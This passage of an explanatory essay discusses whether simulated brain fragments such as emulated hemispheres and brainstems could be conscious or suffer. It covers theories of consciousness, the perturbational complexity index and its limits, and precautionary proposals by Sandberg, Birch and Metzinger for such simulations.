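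Seth reports several replies. Block objects that the argument assumes what it should prove, because if experience depended on the material, it would change during the replacement, and the person might not notice. Others doubt that exact replacement is possible. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals by drifting freely through cell membranes, so a silicon neuron would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some spikes also seem to protect the neuron from harmful by-products of its metabolism, which ties its signalling to its chemistry.

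The argument is weaker for fragments because it relies on a person who keeps insisting that nothing has changed, and an isolated hemisphere makes no such claims. A functionalist could avoid this problem by replacing the whole brain first and disconnecting the hemisphere afterwards.

Fragments also create a problem for functionalists who define mental states only by inputs and outputs. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* expresses such a definition with this formula:

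bₓ(w) = o(δ*(x, w))

Here x is the system's present state, w is a series of future inputs, δ* gives the state those inputs lead to, and o gives the output in that state. Two states count as the same if they would lead to the same outputs for every possible series of inputs. An island of awareness has no outputs, so o never varies and all its states count as the same one, which means this definition would not distinguish a hemisphere in terror from one at rest.

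The paper rejects the definition for another reason, which is that it treats a giant lookup table as equivalent to a brain with the same behaviour. The paper's replacement definition also considers how altering one internal part would change the others. It can apply to a fragment with no outputs, and it is unusually easy to check in an emulation, because modellers can alter any simulated neuron and observe the rest. The paper argues that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious has to identify a relevant structure it lacks.

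Integrated information theory (IIT) does distinguish between a system and a computer simulation of it. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) analysed pairs of small systems made of simple on-off units. In each pair, one system was a basic computer that perfectly simulated the other. The computer performed the same function but did not have the same integrated information, whatever system it simulated. The paper concludes that a computer could simulate the neurons of a human brain without having the brain's experience.

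Under integrated information theory (IIT), whether a computer is conscious depends on its physical parts, not on what they represent. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an ordinary computer would probably divide into many small parts with no meaningful causal structure, regardless of its software. If so, no simulated fragment on such a machine would be in distress, whatever its activity state. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) calls this view "a particularly strong form of anti-functionalism", since it applies even to a flawless simulation.

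Under integrated information theory (IIT), whether an emulated fragment could be conscious depends on the hardware running it. An artificial brain could be conscious if its physical parts affect one another much as neurons do. Moving an emulated hemisphere from a server to such a machine could therefore create an experience without changing the simulated firing. Specialised chips do not necessarily qualify, because many of them still calculate the activity of neurons in software.

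Seth thinks consciousness probably depends on being alive. Living cells constantly rebuild themselves and must keep their internal conditions within narrow limits. He connects emotion to the brain's predictions about the state of the body, which help keep it alive, and suggests that the most basic experience might be a formless feeling of "being alive". In his view, simulating these processes would not produce feeling, just as simulating a storm does not make a computer wet. He presents this as a reason to doubt artificial consciousness, not proof against it, and thinks it becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

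In his view, a living hemisphere in a patient's skull is a better candidate for experience than a perfect emulation of it, because its cells still have to keep themselves alive. But the hemisphere no longer regulates a body, so it may lack much of the function he thinks emotion serves. An emulated brainstem with a simulated body would regulate that body, but nothing in the computer would die if the regulation failed.

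## Tests and precautions for fragment simulations

Theories of consciousness disagree about fragments, so modellers would benefit from a test that works whichever theory is right. The closest to this is the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which measures how complex the brain's response to a pulse is. Researchers developed it for patients with severe brain injuries, who may be unable to hear an instruction or move in reply. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (2026) explains that the pulse acts directly on the cortex, so the test doesn't depend on the patient's senses, movements or cooperation. This makes it attractive for isolated fragments, which can't sense, move or cooperate.

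### How researchers calculate PCI

Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013) introduced the index. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* summarises the calculation, which has four steps:

1. A magnetic coil held against the head sends a brief pulse into the cortex, and EEG electrodes record the next 300 milliseconds. Researchers repeat the pulse many times and average the responses.
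2. A computer estimates where in the cortex the signals came from and compares them with activity before the pulse. It produces a grid with a row for each place and a column for each moment. An entry is 1 if the pulse significantly changed activity there and 0 if it did not.
3. A compression method called Lempel–Ziv counts how many distinct patterns it needs to describe the grid.
4. The researchers divide this count by the number that a random grid of the same size, with the same share of 1s, would need.

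As a formula:

PCI = c · log₂ L / (L · H)

Here c is the number of patterns, L is the number of entries, and H equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), where p is the share of 1s. Suppose a grid has a million entries and a fifth of them are 1s. H is then about 0.72, and a random grid would need about 36,000 patterns. If the real response needs 12,000, its PCI is 0.33.

A response compresses well and scores low if it repeats itself or if many areas do the same thing. It scores high only if the pulse affects many areas and affects them differently.

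### Validation in people who could report

In *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) tested PCI on 150 people, some healthy and some with brain injuries, who could all say whether they had been conscious. A single cut-off separated the conscious from the unconscious cases without error. *Segregated brain state during hypnosis* gives the usual cut-off as 0.31, with lower scores generally taken to indicate unconsciousness.

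Casarotto and colleagues then applied the cut-off to patients who could not report their experiences. It identified 94.7 per cent of those in a minimally conscious state. Nine of 43 vegetative patients also had high scores, and the team suggests that these patients may have a capacity for consciousness that their behaviour does not show. The result for minimally conscious patients is a fairer test of the cut-off than the perfect separation in the first group, because the team had chosen the cut-off to fit that group.

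PCI also seems to detect experience in people who are cut off from their surroundings. According to *Sensory modality defines the relation between EEG Lempel–Ziv diversity and meaningfulness*, PCI falls in non-REM sleep and under general anaesthesia, but not in REM sleep or under ketamine, when unresponsive people can have vivid dreams or hallucinations.

The validation relied on people's reports, so researchers would have classed someone who forgot an experience as unconscious. Nobody in the unconscious group scored high, so if PCI detects rich experiences that are later forgotten, they were probably rare in that group. Someone with a low score might still have a bare sense of presence.

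Measuring PCI in a living isolated hemisphere is difficult because, as Bayne and colleagues note, stimulating epilepsy-prone tissue is risky. They suggest researchers could instead measure the complexity of spontaneous EEG, which also falls during sleep and anaesthesia.

### Easier to measure, harder to interpret

A simulation removes most of the practical difficulties. Modellers can stimulate any neuron and read all the others, so they do not need to estimate a signal's source from scalp recordings.

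In *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity*, Sacha, Tesler and colleagues (2025) calculated PCI in a simulated human brain with 68 regions, each represented by its average activity. They stimulated one region near the front for 50 milliseconds. In the wake-like state, activity spread widely and reached some regions late. In simulated deep sleep, only a few regions responded, mostly soon after the stimulus began. PCI was clearly higher in the wake-like state across 60 runs of each.

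The two states had the same wiring and background drive and differed only in the strength of adaptation, which was 5 pA in the wake-like state and 120 pA in simulated sleep. Few people would think that weakening adaptation made the model's 68 averages conscious, so a high PCI or wake-like firing in a model is weak evidence of experience.

The cut-off of 0.31 may also be meaningless in a simulation. *Nonequilibrium brain dynamics elicited as the origin of perturbative complexity* (2025) describes models of healthy people and patients in which researchers stimulated each of 90 regions in turn and calculated a variant of PCI. The average scores were 130 for healthy people, 122 for minimally conscious patients and 116 for vegetative patients. Standard deviations within the groups were 22 to 28, so one score could not show which group a model belonged to. *Cortico-thalamo-cortical interactions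 modulate electrically evoked EEG responses in mice* explains that the original form of this variant, unlike PCI, has no upper limit of 1. In that study, awake mice averaged 45.5 and anaesthetised mice 16.5.

Complete access to a fragment's neurons can make the results misleading. A modeller could run the fragment twice from the same saved state, once with a pulse and once without, and count every difference as a response. In many simulated networks, one extra spike eventually changes the timing of most later spikes, so the differences would spread everywhere and look almost random, which would produce a high score. To avoid this, modellers have to repeat the test with different random inputs and keep only the consistent part of the response.

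Researchers often cite integrated information theory to justify PCI, but under that theory, whether a computer is conscious depends on its physical parts, not on the neurons it simulates. Anyone who applies PCI to software needs another justification, such as functionalism.

### Does a human cut-off apply to a fragment?

In *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?* (2020), Cecconi, Laureys and Annen object to using measures such as PCI to look for islands of awareness. They accept that high complexity seems necessary for consciousness, but see no evidence that it is sufficient, since unconscious networks could also be complex. A single number may also fail to capture other general features of experience, such as a first-person perspective and a sense of the present.

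Their second objection is that the PCI cut-off for consciousness in people may not apply to isolated tissue. Electrically stimulated slices of cortex score about 0.2 on a version of PCI adapted for slices, a score that would indicate unconsciousness in a person. Cecconi and colleagues compare this to taking a bird's temperature. A person with a resting temperature of 40°C is ill, but that is about normal for a bird. A vet can learn what is normal by observing healthy birds, but researchers cannot calibrate PCI for islands of awareness in the same way, because they cannot get a report or any other independent sign of experience from an island.

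Bayne and colleagues replied in *From Complexity to Consciousness*. They agree that consciousness has many dimensions, but argue that a marker need not capture them all. Crying is a marker of pain, although nobody would define pain as crying. They also agree that researchers cannot directly compare scores from slices with scores from people, but point out that anyone who thinks animals are conscious already relies on markers validated in humans. They favour complexity measures partly because these could help explain features of experience such as its unity and richness.

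Their original article describes how to extend a measure gradually. Researchers first check it against the reports of awake people, then against the delayed reports of people who had been dreaming or under ketamine, and then apply it to patients with brain injuries. Results that agree with other validated measures add confidence. Bayne and colleagues compare this to the development of the thermometer, which helped scientists explain heat before they fully understood it.

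The method has already been used in other species. *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* reports that PCI in rats falls sharply from wakefulness to anaesthesia, and that sleep-like silent periods seem to prevent complex responses. But an intact rat is much more like an intact person than an isolated hemisphere is, and an isolated hemisphere can never give a delayed report. Agreement between measures is also less reassuring than it seems, because they could all simply be responding to slow waves, which lower PCI, make the spectral exponent more negative and reduce EEG complexity.

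The reply covers living fragments better than simulated ones. Bayne and colleagues set aside the worry that consciousness depends on its material because their candidates are made of neurons, unlike artificial intelligence that runs on silicon. An emulation also runs on silicon, so the worry still applies to it. Researchers could try to calibrate PCI on a whole-brain emulation that talks, then disconnect parts of it. But an accurate emulation would presumably say it was conscious whether or not it was, since it would copy the processes that produce such statements. This leaves Cecconi and colleagues' objection unanswered for software.

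### Why a high score does not reveal distress

Even if PCI detected every experience correctly, it would not distinguish a pleasant one from a terrifying one, because it measures how varied and widespread a response is. Under ketamine, for example, PCI can stay high whether or not the experience is frightening. Cecconi and colleagues add that suffering seems to require a sense that an experience is one's own, which PCI doesn't measure either.

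A more direct approach would be to train a decoder, a program that infers mental states from brain activity, to recognise distress. Researchers have used decoders to infer the content of dreams, and Bayne and colleagues mention the method as a possible way to study islands of awareness. If scientists had recorded a person's brain activity during pain and comfort before scanning the brain, they could look for the same patterns in the emulation. However, the decoder would have learned those patterns from a connected brain. A fragment might show the same pattern without the feeling, or feel bad while producing a pattern the decoder wasn't trained on.

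The usual evidence that an animal dislikes something is that it works to make it stop. A modeller could run a similar test by letting certain neurons in a fragment switch off part of its input and seeing whether the fragment learned to do so. The model would have to be able to learn, and the test would give it a means of action that an island lacks. Learning to switch off the input would be some evidence of aversion, but a simple learning rule can produce the same behaviour without any feeling.

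### Treating a piece like the original

Since no test can settle whether a simulated fragment feels distress, several philosophers have proposed rules for acting under uncertainty. As a precaution, Sandberg proposes treating an emulation like its original, which would give an emulated mouse at least the protection of a laboratory mouse.

The rule is unclear for a fragment because the original could be any of three things:

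- If it is the whole animal, a simulated patch of a mouse's visual cortex deserves as much care as a mouse, which seems excessive.
- If it is the same patch inside the working brain, the patch contributed to the mouse's experiences but probably had none of its own.
- If it is the same patch after surgeons have cut it out, the rule refers modellers to isolated living tissue, whose capacity for experience is also unknown.

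The third reading makes the most sense, because it compares the simulation with something that has lost the same connections. It is most useful for a brainstem, since doctors already have reason to give pain relief to children without a cortex. It is least useful for a hemisphere, because a living disconnected hemisphere produces slow waves and a simulated one might not.

Sandberg lets evidence override the rule. He told Ars Technica, in *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, that electrical activity unlike the real animal's would suggest a poor simulation. The equivalent of an epileptic seizure might also suggest no consciousness, although he found that case more worrying. The first exception can be misleading for fragments. A simulated hemisphere with strong background drive has more wake-like activity than a real disconnected hemisphere, and this difference makes experience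 more likely.

### A brainstem rule and a moratorium

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch classes a brain organoid as a "sentience candidate" if it has a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. He uses the term for a system whose sentience is a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore.

Applied to software, this proposal gives the most protection to a simulated brainstem. The lack of a brainstem does not prove that a hemisphere is safe to simulate, because several theories allow experience in a hemisphere kept active by other means. Sleep–wake cycles are also weaker evidence in software than in living tissue. A modeller could make a patch of simulated cortex alternate between sleep and wake states by changing its adaptation on a timer, while a simulated brainstem with fear circuits might show no cycle because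 its builders left out the arousal chemicals.

Thomas Metzinger, whose stricter test for suffering requires a self-model, wants to avoid such systems altogether. io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* quotes his argument that the first conscious machines would be like infants that scientists had deliberately created with cognitive and emotional deficits. He argues that the machines would experience these deficits and have no representative on any ethics committee. The comparison fits fragments well because modellers choose what a fragment will lack.

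In 2021, Thomas Metzinger called for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, describes the main worry behind such proposals: researchers might create suffering on an enormous scale by mistake, and they could not stop it if they didn't know it was there. John Basl shares the concern but prefers more modest measures to reduce the risk.

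The scope of a moratorium depends on what "knowingly risks" means. If any non-zero probability counts, the moratorium would ban the small cortical circuits that engineers use to test computer chips. If the risk has to be substantial, those circuits would be allowed, but emulations of a hemisphere or brainstem probably would not. Such a ban would also block some of the work that could reduce the uncertainty, including simulations that separate the effects of losing the thalamus from those of losing arousal chemicals.

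| Fragment | Sandberg's rule, with isolated tissue as the original | Birch's proposal, applied to software | Metzinger's moratorium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small cortical circuit | Treat like a slice or slab | No reason for concern from the brainstem | Allowed, unless any risk counts |
| Cortical region | Treat like a disconnected lobe | No reason for concern from the brainstem | Depends on the region and the threshold |
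| Hemisphere without its arousal system | Treat like a disconnected hemisphere, if it is in a similar state | No clear answer if an artificial arousal system drives it | Probably banned |
| Brainstem without cortex | Treat like a child or animal without a cortex | Sentience candidate if it regulates arousal and produces cycles | Probably banned |

Chomanski argues that protecting emulations depends more on designing institutions than on individual ethics. Emulations are vulnerable because their operators control everything they need and can withhold it. He favours several competing institutions over one central authority. Competition might protect an emulated person who could complain to a rival institution, but a fragment cannot complain to anyone. Its protection would depend on outside reviewers who had the right to inspect it without an invitation.

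### Practical safeguards and what they cost

Modellers could keep simulated cortex in slow waves by raising its adaptation, at least when nobody needs it awake. This is easy to do and probably makes experience less likely, but it doesn't rule experience out, because people woken from deep sleep often report experiences. Slow waves also make a fragment useless for studying waking perception. They are a rhythm of the cortex, so this safeguard would do little for a simulated brainstem. There, modellers would do better to set the signals for breathing and injury to healthy resting levels.

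Modellers can also leave out circuits that evoke unpleasant feelings, such as those in the midbrain and insula. For a visual cortex model, they may only need to end the model before the hippocampus and amygdala, which would take away little of scientific value. Removing the insula from a hemisphere model would make it less accurate and could still leave likely sources of distress, since the patient Roger suffered from pain even after losing nearly all of his insula. Removing the midbrain from a brainstem model would make it useless for many experiments.

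Blocking particular signals would do less damage to the model. Sandberg suggested to Ars Technica that "virtual painkillers" could work better than real ones by leaving out the signals that correspond to pain. This should help most when pain signals enter from a simulated body. An isolated hemisphere receives no such signals, so any distress would have to arise from its own activity, which the painkiller would not block.

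Limiting run time reduces the total possible distress but does not prevent it. The woman with Parkinson's disease felt despair within five seconds. Short runs can also add up: if modellers stimulated 90 regions separately, repeated each test 60 times and simulated two seconds per test, they would run the fragment for three hours in total. So they should limit the combined simulated time across all runs and copies, not just the length of each run. Pausing a fragment stops its activity without deleting it, but Live Science reports that Sandberg is unsure whether scientists may store a damaged emulation while they try to make a better one.

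Recording the background drive takes almost no extra work. Modellers would publish its strength and pattern, along with the adaptation settings, the target firing rates and the state the fragment reached. Other researchers could use this record to tell whether wake-like activity arose from the wiring or from tuning, and to reassess old models if a theory gained support, though the record would not protect a fragment during the run. Saving the neurons' activity as well would let later researchers study a run without repeating it.

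*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) recommends, more generally, progressing gradually towards systems that are more likely to be conscious, with strict safety protocols and advice from outside experts. For fragments, the stages should not be ordered by number of neurons. Sandberg has worried about CyberChild, an early model with only 21 neurons per region, because it connected many brain regions. By the same reasoning, a small brainstem model with circuits for fear and breathlessness should come later and receive closer review than a much larger patch of visual cortex.
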